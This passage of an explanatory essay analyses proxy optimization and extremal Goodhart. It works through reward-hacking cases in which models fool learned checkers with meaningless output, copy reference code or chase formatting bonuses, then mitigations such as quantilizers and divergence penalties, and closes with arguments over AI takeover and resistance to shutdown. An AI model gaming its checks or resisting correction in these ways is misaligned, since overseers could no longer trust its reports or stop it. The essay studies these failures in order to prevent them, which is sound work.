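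The formula for average speed works just as its author would expect when a car is stationary, but its relation to the goal changes because real drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. A hand-written proxy can therefore suffer extremal Goodhart even though its author can calculate every score in advance. To prevent this failure, the author would have had to anticipate a car parked on the ramp.

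Pan and colleagues also found failures where the proxy and the goal were positively correlated, even strongly, but none where the correlation was very high. The five failures in nine cases can't be used to estimate how often hand-written proxies fail, because the researchers deliberately built flaws into all nine.

OpenAI Five is the usual example of a flawed reward that did little harm. It was a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2018) based the reward mostly on statistics that human players follow, such as kills, deaths and wealth. A bug added a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. The team still beat amateur and semi-professional players.

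This shows that a reward can be useful without being right everywhere, but it is a mild test. The bug was a false penalty, which pushes an optimizer away from the cases it affects. A large false bonus for dying would have been a much harder test, because false bonuses attract an optimizer. Training that deliberately lowers a model's scores for unfamiliar designs relies on this difference between penalties and bonuses. The test was also mild because games often end before anyone reaches the top level, so the agents could avoid the penalty without losing much.

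Rewarding an agent for hand-chosen statistics can train it better than rewarding it only for the goal. An earlier one-against-one version of OpenAI's agent trained about ten times more slowly when it was rewarded only for winning, and it reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version.

### Rules and learned checkers for language models

Developers of language models now use both kinds of proxy on a large scale. One developer, DeepSeek, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used written rules to reward answers in mathematics, coding and logic because models had exploited neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

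DeepSeek trained one model with rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For another model, it used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety on general requests, which rules cannot check. It added these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. That decision reflects an experienced developer's judgement, but it is not a comparison of the two kinds of proxy on the same task.

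Hand-written rules often reject right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied programs that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average. For example, they could fail to match 90° with 0.5π. They also missed more right answers from stronger models.

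The researchers then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Training this way brought a 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. They then trained the checker to recognize correct answers, which raised its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. But after about 450 rounds of training against the improved checker, the larger model began producing meaningless text or a single symbol, such as an opening brace, which the checker accepted as correct. The larger model's rewards rose sharply while its actual accuracy fell.

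Not all learned checkers had this weakness. Huang and colleagues tried to fool several of them with wrong answers in 13 styles, including the two below. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepted, both measured on answers that the rules had rejected:

| Learned checker | Precision | Recall | Fooled by a false assurance | Fooled by an empty symbol |
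| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers' own | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first, which gives misleading text more chance to influence the result. When the researchers used xVerify-3B in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o, the stronger model they used as the standard.

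The small checker that Huang and colleagues started with was also easy to fool in these tests, but the model in training never exploited it. They suspect the model was not capable enough to find the weakness. One successful training run therefore does not show that a proxy will withstand a stronger optimizer.

The rules' errors are less dangerous for the same reason that OpenAI Five's bug was. A model gains nothing from right answers that the rules reject, but it can gain a lot from wrong answers that a checker accepts. The modest 2.3-point benefit from adding a learned checker may not reflect the quality of the checker alone, because Huang and colleagues trained a model from the Qwen2.5 family. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes work in which even random or incorrect rewards could work as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math from the same family.

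Models exploit hand-written rules too. In *Kevin* (2025), a program rewarded models for writing fast code for graphics chips. Some models copied the reference solution, or rewrote only its simple parts and left the parts that took the most computation unchanged. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), the reward for medical research included a small bonus for correct formatting. The formatting score rose steadily, but the answers did not clearly become more accurate.

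In both projects, the developers could read the rule, see what was wrong and change it. *Kevin* gave zero to any answer that used the standard library's functions, and *QuarkMedSearch* paid the formatting bonus only for correct answers. A learned checker is harder to repair because its mistakes don't correspond to a line that someone can edit.

Some rewards are partly written and partly learned. *Rubric Dropout* trained models with rubrics, lists of written criteria for a good answer, and used a language model to judge whether an answer met each criterion. A stronger model graded the same answers by the same criteria to give the gold score. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

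Both judges used the same criteria, so the growing gap between them came from the judging, not from gaps in the rubric. The result is therefore evidence about learned scorers, even though the criteria were written. As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* ignored a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Ignoring about half of them raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones, though the scores still declined after their peaks.

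*AutoRule* (2025) used a language model to extract written rules from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Models trained with these rules kept their win rate after step 52, while win rates fell for models trained with two comparison methods. A third comparison method, which corrected for answer length, also avoided the decline.

### A comparison at equal accuracy

People write rules when the goal is easy to state and train proxies when it is not. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes using rules to check mathematics and programming problems and a reward model to score creative writing. If learned proxies fail more often in practice, it may be because they are used for harder goals.

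A fair test would compare proxies that are equally accurate in the observed range. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a guarantee that helps to define such a test. If proxy and goal have a correlation r in the old data, and the optimizer has moved a chi-squared divergence of χ² from them, then:

gain in G ≥ [gain in M − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Gains are measured in standard deviations of the old data. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a goal gain of at least 0.375, but with a proxy gain of 0.5, the goal could fall by 0.125. The guarantee is the same for learned and hand-written proxies, so they can differ in general only in how close they usually come to the worst case.

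Researchers could test whether learned proxies extrapolate worse by choosing several tasks in which a simulator measures the goal. People and learning algorithms would each build many proxies from the same cases, and the researchers would pair learned and hand-written proxies that had the same correlation with the goal in those cases. They would then apply the same optimizer to each pair and compare the goal at equal values of χ². Learned proxies would extrapolate worse if they usually led to worse results than their hand-written counterparts as χ² grew. A third group of proxies, with formulas chosen by people and parameters fitted to data, would show whether the difference came from the formula or the fitting.

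Matching learned and hand-written proxies for accuracy would be difficult for goals such as good writing, because nobody can write a rule as accurate as a good reward model. Researchers could train the reward model on less data until it was no more accurate than the rule, but the result might not apply to the better reward models that developers use.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. *PRO-CUA* (2026) comes close in that it used both learned and rule-based rewards to train agents to use websites, starting from the same set of situations. The learned rewards produced higher success rates, but the two kinds of reward were not matched for accuracy.

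*SeekJudge* (2026) compared three learned judges of computer use with a rule-based check that also served as the final test. After 75 training steps, pass rates according to the learned judges had risen by 2.9, 4.2 and 25.0 points more than pass rates under the rule-based check. Learned proxies can therefore differ greatly. Huang and colleagues' two most accurate checkers also had the same precision but very different resistance to tricks. A study with only one learned and one hand-written proxy would thus reveal little about either kind.

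## Limiting how far a proxy is optimized

Developers who cannot find a better proxy can optimize their current one less. They can choose at random among high-scoring options, stop training early, penalize a policy for moving away from familiar behaviour, or lower the scores of unfamiliar outputs. These methods give some protection if the proxy is flawed, but they achieve less of the goal if it is sound.

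We can compare them using the invented reward model that overrates one output in 1,000 by 10 points and scores the rest exactly right. Suppose the overrated outputs have a real quality of 0, and the quality of the language model's other outputs follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

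Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. The quantilizer therefore takes any action with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. If h(a) is the action's hidden harm, which is never negative, then:

sum of Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, so with q = 1% it is at most 100 times as large. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher proxy score, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

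If the language model's ordinary outputs are the trusted distribution, the quantilizer does as follows:

| q | Flawed picks | Average proxy score | Average real quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.43 | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 6.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 0 |

Harm here means how much the proxy overrates an output, and it reaches the limit of 0.01/q in every row. Drawing more outputs does not increase the risk, unlike in best-of-n sampling. If q is 1%, then 10% of the picks are flawed whether the developer draws a thousand outputs or a million.

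The table also shows that, as Demski and Garrabrant warn, lowering q seems to keep improving performance until a failure that may be sudden. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its errors or choose an acceptable risk.

Because the guarantee is relative, it gives little protection if the trusted distribution contains rare disasters. Suppose one human action in 10,000 causes a disaster, and the proxy ranks that action near the top. A quantilizer with q = 1% takes it once in every 100 choices on average. The designers might not know about the risk, since a record of 3,000 human actions has a 74% chance of containing no disaster.

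Repeated choices make this worse. Over 100 choices, the quantilizer has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 1% for a person. The difference can be far larger if a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it requires ten particular steps, and a person would take each 1% of the time. A person would take all ten about once in 10²⁰ attempts, but if the proxy ranks each step highest, a quantilizer that chooses every step separately takes all ten every time.

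Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of 100, but the chosen plans have a lower average value. If a plan's value is the sum of ten independent step values that each follow a standard bell curve, the average total is 26.7 when each step is chosen from its top 1% and 8.4 when the whole plan is chosen from the top 1% of plans.

The guarantee also requires that an action can be much worse than its proxy score indicates but not much better. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The trusted distribution does no harm on average, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, the quantilizer takes only harmful actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, no strategy except copying the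 trusted distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the recorded human attempts with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. An agent that fully optimized the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat the full optimizers on all three tasks. But compared with imitating all the attempts, quantilizing clearly helped only with the hopping robot and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied.

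### Stopping before the goal can fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out a rule for when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each policy is a point in a region with flat sides. A reward is a direction in that space, and the directions of the proxy and the goal differ by an angle θ.

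Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the goal if θ is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, for instance when the probability of an action falls to zero and can't go lower. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary, which may lower the goal.

Suppose the slide is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. For each unit of distance, the proxy rises cos φ times as fast as it would in its own direction. The goal's direction could be up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ to the slide, and the goal falls if that angle is more than 90°. The rule is therefore to stop when:

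cos φ < sin θ

With θ = 30°, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its full rate. At a wall where φ is 70°, the proxy rises at 0.34 of its full rate, so training stops. In the worst case, where the goal's direction is 100° from the slide, continuing would lower the goal by 0.17 per unit of distance. But if the goal's direction is on the other side of the proxy's, 40° from the slide, continuing would raise the goal by 0.77 per unit of distance.

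Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks with randomly generated goals and proxies. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. In the other four fifths of the experiments, the rule could only lower the reward or leave it unchanged.

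The rule needs an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too high, training stops sooner than necessary, but if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with a costly but reliable measure of the goal, such as expert judgement. The estimate would have to cover every situation the policy could reach, because a proxy that is accurate in the observed range but badly wrong elsewhere can have a large θ that tests within the range would not detect.

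### Penalties for moving away from a base policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the goal over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy.

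The paper's main theorem gives a minimum gain in the goal for a given proxy gain and chi-squared divergence. Its authors therefore train the policy to maximize:

M − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here M is the policy's average proxy reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. With r = 0.8 the penalty is 0.6σ√χ², and with r = 0.95 it is 0.31σ√χ². If M minus the penalty is higher than it is for the base policy, the policy must also do better on the goal. The theorem does not guarantee that such a policy exists. Like other chi-squared bounds, it does not cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

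Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence instead. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked no better than stopping training early. KL divergence hardly increases when a policy makes a rare output much more likely.

In the example with flawed outputs, suppose we set the strength of the KL and χ² penalties so that either one would let average quality rise by one standard deviation if no outputs were flawed. With the flawed outputs included, the model trained with the KL penalty produces a flawed output 93% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the χ² penalty. Training with the KL penalty multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, while with the χ² penalty the factor grows only linearly.

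It also matters whether the penalty compares only the actions or the situations they lead to as well. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They tested this on five tasks, with these median results on the goal, where higher is better:

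| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | Chi-squared, situations and actions | Trained on the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
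| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the traffic and blood sugar policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the goal itself, but the pandemic policy only 11%.

On the blood sugar task, most of the improvement came from including situations in the penalty rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. A KL penalty that included situations scored −48.9, close to the −47.6 for chi-squared. The choice of divergence mattered more for watering tomatoes, where KL scored 6.86 and chi-squared scored 9.17.

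These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by measuring the goal. Liu, Sun and Zheng object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) that nobody can do this when the goal is unknown. They also found that the penalized policies still visited some situations that the base policy never did. The network that estimates the divergence had not been trained enough to detect all of these situations, and training it longer reduced the problem.

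Their own method trains the policy for the worst goal that is consistent with a given r. It has a tighter guarantee, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

gain in G ≥ r × gain in M − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in M)²)

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this guarantees a goal gain of 0.46, compared with 0.375 under the original theorem. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the goal could still fall by as much as 0.12.

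Liu and colleagues choose r by how well the resulting policy does in its own worst case, which doesn't require measuring the goal. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with the original method. But they excluded from these scores any run that entered situations unknown to the base policy, and reported separately how often this happened. The scores are therefore little evidence about the cases that matter most for extremal Goodhart, where the correlation places no limit on how badly a policy can do on the goal.

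### Lower scores for unfamiliar outputs

A penalty can also apply to single outputs. Conservative objective models build this caution into the proxy during training, while Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores when choosing among n outputs:

cautious score = M(s) − λ × novelty(s)

The novelty score comes from a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical outputs. The score is the network's squared error, which is larger on unfamiliar outputs. A network that is too good at reproducing these signals is less useful, because it also reproduces them for unfamiliar outputs.

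They trained the small network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Low novelty alone | Cautious score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
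| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar output worked better. The reward model was such a poor proxy on those two tests that they cannot show whether caution preserves the benefit of a good proxy.

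Familiarity is also a proxy, and it may have worked partly because it favoured answers in the right format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The cautious score ranked it 996th. In another example, the cautious score moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n sampling in a simplified model. But the proof assumes that the reward model scores familiar features correctly and that unfamiliar features have no effect on the goal. Under these assumptions, unfamiliar features can distort the proxy score but can never improve an output.

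Huang and colleagues instead apply a chi-squared penalty when selecting outputs, accepting or rejecting each one at random. They prove that a suitable penalty keeps the results from eventually getting worse as more outputs are drawn, which can happen with best-of-n sampling. Yu and colleagues consider this method too cautious because it treats all unlikely outputs alike, including those the reward model would score accurately.

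### The cost when the proxy was sound

The invented example lets us compare the price of each remedy with the protection it gives. The middle column assumes that no outputs are flawed, so the proxy equals the goal, and the last column assumes that one output in 1,000 is flawed:

| Method | Average quality if the proxy is sound | Flawed picks if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |
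| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 2.67 | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1.75 | 1% |
| Chi-squared penalty for r = 0.95 | 1.78 | 17% |
| Chi-squared penalty for r = 0.8 | 1.23 | 3% |
| Cautious score, equal weights | 2.29 | 0% to 63% |

With a sound proxy, the remedies achieve 18% to 62% less than best-of-1,000 sampling. Early stopping can't be included in this table, but its average loss in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments was similar, at 10–44%. The quantilizer does well here partly because the proxy's errors all go in one direction, as the quantilizer's guarantee assumes.

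The figure of 2.29 for the cautious score applies when novelty is unrelated to quality. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, so that better outputs tend to be less familiar, the figure drops to 1.62. The method avoids almost all flawed outputs if they look unfamiliar, but it gives no protection if they look ordinary.

A less restrictive remedy would reject only the bad novel outputs, but the existing data don't show which ones are bad. An output that is unlike any in the records and gets a very high score could be brilliant or flawed, and the records and the proxy would be the same either way. Any rule that relies only on the records and the proxy must treat the output the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

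A rule against pushing medical markers to unusual levels would have spared women the extra fractures from high doses of fluoride, but it would also have stopped doctors from lowering LDL to 30 mg/dL, which prevented heart attacks. Trials had to count fractures and heart attacks to show which treatment was harmful and which was beneficial.

These methods can still help decide when to collect such evidence. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their rule to find the point where uncertainty about the goal begins to matter, then pausing to gather more information about it. Training could continue if this reduced the uncertainty enough.

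## The argument that this failure makes powerful AI dangerous

Pausing to collect evidence works only if the harm so far is limited and someone can still stop the optimizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think neither would be true of an AI far more capable than people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such an AI would wipe out humanity. Much of their case is extremal Goodhart on the largest possible scale, and we can set it out as four premises:

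1. An AI's objective is a proxy that fits human goals in ordinary cases.
2. A capable enough AI can reach states of the world far outside those cases.
3. In those states, the proxy and the goal diverge.
4. The divergence is large and hard to undo.

The claim that the objective is a proxy is the easiest to support. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains, developers cannot directly give an AI a wish to be helpful, so they train it using outward signs such as people's approval. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to be written down in full. Even if the objective were specified perfectly, the trained model would miss it by some amount, because the network may be unable to represent the best solution, its data are finite, and training stops short of the optimum.

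The Alignment Forum's *Edge instantiation* argues that advanced AI systems would search many more options than people can imagine, so a system that gains new abilities may go from ordinary solutions to extreme ones. In AI Frontiers' example, an AI trained on approval finds that it can get more approval by drugging people.

### Why the top score tends to go to an odd case

Edge instantiation is Yudkowsky's term for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a "weird extreme". The researcher Bill Hibbard suggested using pictures of smiling people to train an AI to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill the universe with microscopic smiling faces instead.

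The objective in this story rewards the number of smiles but not their size. A face one tenth as wide needs about a thousandth of the material, so the AI can make the most smiles by making every face as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the point more generally that optimizing some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Bad outcomes are then much more likely than if the AI chose at random among everything that counts as a smile. Optimizers also tend to pick cases that the proxy overrates, as LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* describes, and this makes bad outcomes even more likely.

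Simple patches may not help. Suppose someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and it floods the building because its objective rises with the amount of water. If its owner forbids it from moving more than 50 kg, it can build other machines to carry the rest. If its score stops rising once the cauldron is full, it can still add water to raise the probability that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

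These invented stories show that a sensible-sounding rule can allow an extreme solution, but not how often a trained AI would look for one.

### Sugar, sucralose and hunger

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave us our taste for sugar. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might have a strange preference. With enough control over the world, it might satisfy that preference with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

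The analogy shows that selection for one thing can produce a liking for another, and that the difference may stay hidden until the environment changes. It can't show how large the difference would be in an AI. Hunger suggests a milder conclusion. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that evolution gave us hunger too, and that it is easy to satisfy and compatible with being a good person. But most people would steal if they had no other way to eat. An AI's odd preference is therefore most dangerous when escaping human control is the best way to satisfy it.

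The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was then about to join Anthropic, describes another difference between training and evolution in his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before developers train them to behave well. Carlsmith argues that this makes those concepts more likely to shape what an AI wants, though he concedes that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it.

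An AI might also care about what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", a value slightly different from honesty. It leads to honest behaviour in every test but differs from honesty in some other cases. Safety depends on whether the AI will meet those cases and whether its behaviour in them would be dangerous.

### What the mathematics needs

The goal can fall behind the proxy without causing a catastrophe. In the bell-curve model of Majka and El-Mhamdi, the expected goal keeps rising however far the optimizer goes. An AI with such a proxy would be less useful than its score suggested, but that would not make it dangerous.

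Yudkowsky could reply that this model assumes extreme cases differ from ordinary ones only in degree. A universe of tiny smiling faces differs in kind from a room of happy people, as Robert Wadlow's height did from that of other tall men.

Maier and colleagues try to give the argument a firmer basis with theorems showing that strong optimization can stop helping the goal, or harm it, if the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the goal. They argue that the error of a general-purpose AI can grow in so many ways that the harmful case is a "plausible default". Since nobody can find in advance the point where more optimization starts to do harm, they call for a limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or using smaller models.

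The theorems support a weaker conclusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an unrelated error that has a very heavy tail. By their rule of thumb, keeping fewer than the top 14% of cases can be counterproductive, even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. But as selection gets stronger, the goal's average value only falls back to 0.5, where it was before any optimization.

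Whether that counts as a disaster depends on the starting point. For a language model, the starting point could be its ordinary answers. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* describes a version of the argument in which it is a random arrangement of all the matter the AI can reach, which would almost certainly contain no people.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that the harm can be unlimited, but only by constructing a case in which the error's tail is heaviest where the goal's value is lowest. A powerful AI might fit that description, since a plan that deceives its judges could be both very harmful and very overrated, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

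Maier and colleagues' definition of the proxy is also a problem. They set M = exp(−L), where L is the training loss. If the loss can't be negative, M can't exceed 1, so a model's proxy score can be far above its goal value only if the goal value is very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss a similar case and say that their theorems do not apply, because the error and the goal are probably not independent. With such a proxy, we need to know how bad the worst of the high-scoring models are, and we can't learn that by comparing tails.

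Maier and colleagues are right that we can't rule out the harmful case, but we can't rule out the harmless one either. This uncertainty may justify caution, because even a small chance of an irreversible disaster matters a great deal. But it doesn't help us set the limit, because we can't tell whether a given safety margin is large enough if we can't locate the turning point.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a good proxy can fail badly even when the system optimizing it has no superhuman ability. In it, a recommender system adjusts what it suggests to a user's answers, while the user's tastes drift toward its suggestions. The proxy gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight, so it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score achieved less than 2%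 of the best available goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly describe this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

### Whether small errors stay small

Yudkowsky calls human value "fragile", meaning that a future missing just one part of it could be worthless. For example, an AI whose values left out our dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect moment forever.

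Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that removing a part is very different from getting it slightly wrong. A human face is fragile in the same sense, because it looks badly wrong without a nose, but networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace suggests that people who try to write down human values from memory forget whole parts of them, while a network that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes.

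We can see the difference in a simple model. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among ten things that people value equally. If more of one thing can partly make up for less of another, we can add the square roots of the ten amounts to get the total value. If everything is essential, we can multiply the amounts and take the tenth root, so that the total is zero if any amount is zero. The AI uses the right formula but gives the tenth thing too little weight, and it optimizes perfectly. It then achieves these shares of the best possible value:

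| Weight on the tenth thing (correct value: 1) | If things can replace each other | If everything is essential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 70% |
| 0 | 95% | 0% |

Halving the weight does little harm in either column, which supports Grace. The disaster requires both a weight of zero and something essential.

Training can give a feature zero weight if it never varies in the data. The two parts were always equal in the robot-leg records, so there was no reason in the data to keep them equal. Similarly, if everyone who expresses approval during training is sober, an AI might learn to value the approval of drugged people just as highly, because nothing in the data shows that sobriety matters.

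Grace's comparison with faces is more reassuring about an AI that mostly imitates people than about one that searches for extreme solutions. A network that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas an optimizer searches for the output with the highest score. The protein designs that failed in the laboratory came from such a search.

In "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. It could behave well for many reasons, some of which might not lead to good behaviour once it had more power. This is a good reason not to rely on average behaviour, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors would be catastrophic.

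### Whether the goal is clear at the extremes

So far we have assumed that people's goal has a definite value in every possible world. The writer Scott Alexander questioned this in 2018, in a passage that Carlsmith's earlier essay quotes. Most moral theories agree about everyday cases, for example that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but they lead to very different worlds when taken to extremes. Maximizing pleasure alone might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following a religious theory might mean having everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

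Alexander compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

A person can believe in several of these theories at once, because everyday life rarely forces a choice between them. An AI could learn everything about such a person's judgements and still not know which extreme world the person would want. Better training would not solve this, because the person may not know either. Someone who thinks moral questions have objective answers could reply that the goal is definite but unknown, but the AI's developers would still not know what it is.

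Carlsmith points out that the argument also applies to people. If any small difference in values leads to a worthless future under extreme optimization, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to one another. For example, some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endless repetition that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Grace concludes, more hopefully, that human values cover a region, and that a future run by an AI whose values fell inside it might be no worse than one run by other people.

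Both points weaken the claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, but neither shows that a trained AI would end up inside the human region. Alexander's examples also suggest a reason to avoid extreme worlds, at least until people have had time to consider them. Carlsmith's later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that people may want AI's help extending their concepts to a very different world.

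### Whether a powerful AI has to maximize

The danger is greatest if an AI takes every opportunity to increase its score. Grace doubts that useful systems need to work this way. A household robot could follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier. If maximizers tend to cause expensive side effects, companies also have a reason to build something less single-minded. Short-term goals would reduce the danger too. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to spend that time acquiring resources.

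Carlsmith accepts much more of Yudkowsky and Soares's case than Grace does. Carlsmith grants that extreme optimization of long-term values that are not exactly right would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current methods are unlikely to get an AI's values exactly right. But Carlsmith argues that developers need only an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown, rather than one they would trust to run the universe. Its motives could be quite strange as long as it reliably refuses, just as an image classifier can recognize cats well enough without seeing them as people do.

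One reply is that any part of a system can introduce optimization. An AI that accepts any good-enough plan may still pick an extreme one if one of its components ranks the acceptable plans by something else, such as how little disk space they use. Carlsmith also expects companies to want AI systems that pursue results over years. Such a system might find a harmful plan that technically breaks none of its rules, as when the cauldron-filler built other machines to carry the water.

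### Whether people could correct the AI in time

Doctors could stop the intensive treatment in ACCORD because they were counting deaths and the drugs could not prevent them from stopping. But an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help it reach that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. People might then die as a side effect of the AI's use of the world's resources, as Soares argued in a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

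Extremal Goodhart explains why the result of an AI takeover might be terrible, but we need a separate argument to show that an AI would attempt one and succeed. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning that would lead an AI to take over the world applies even if its long-term values are perfect.

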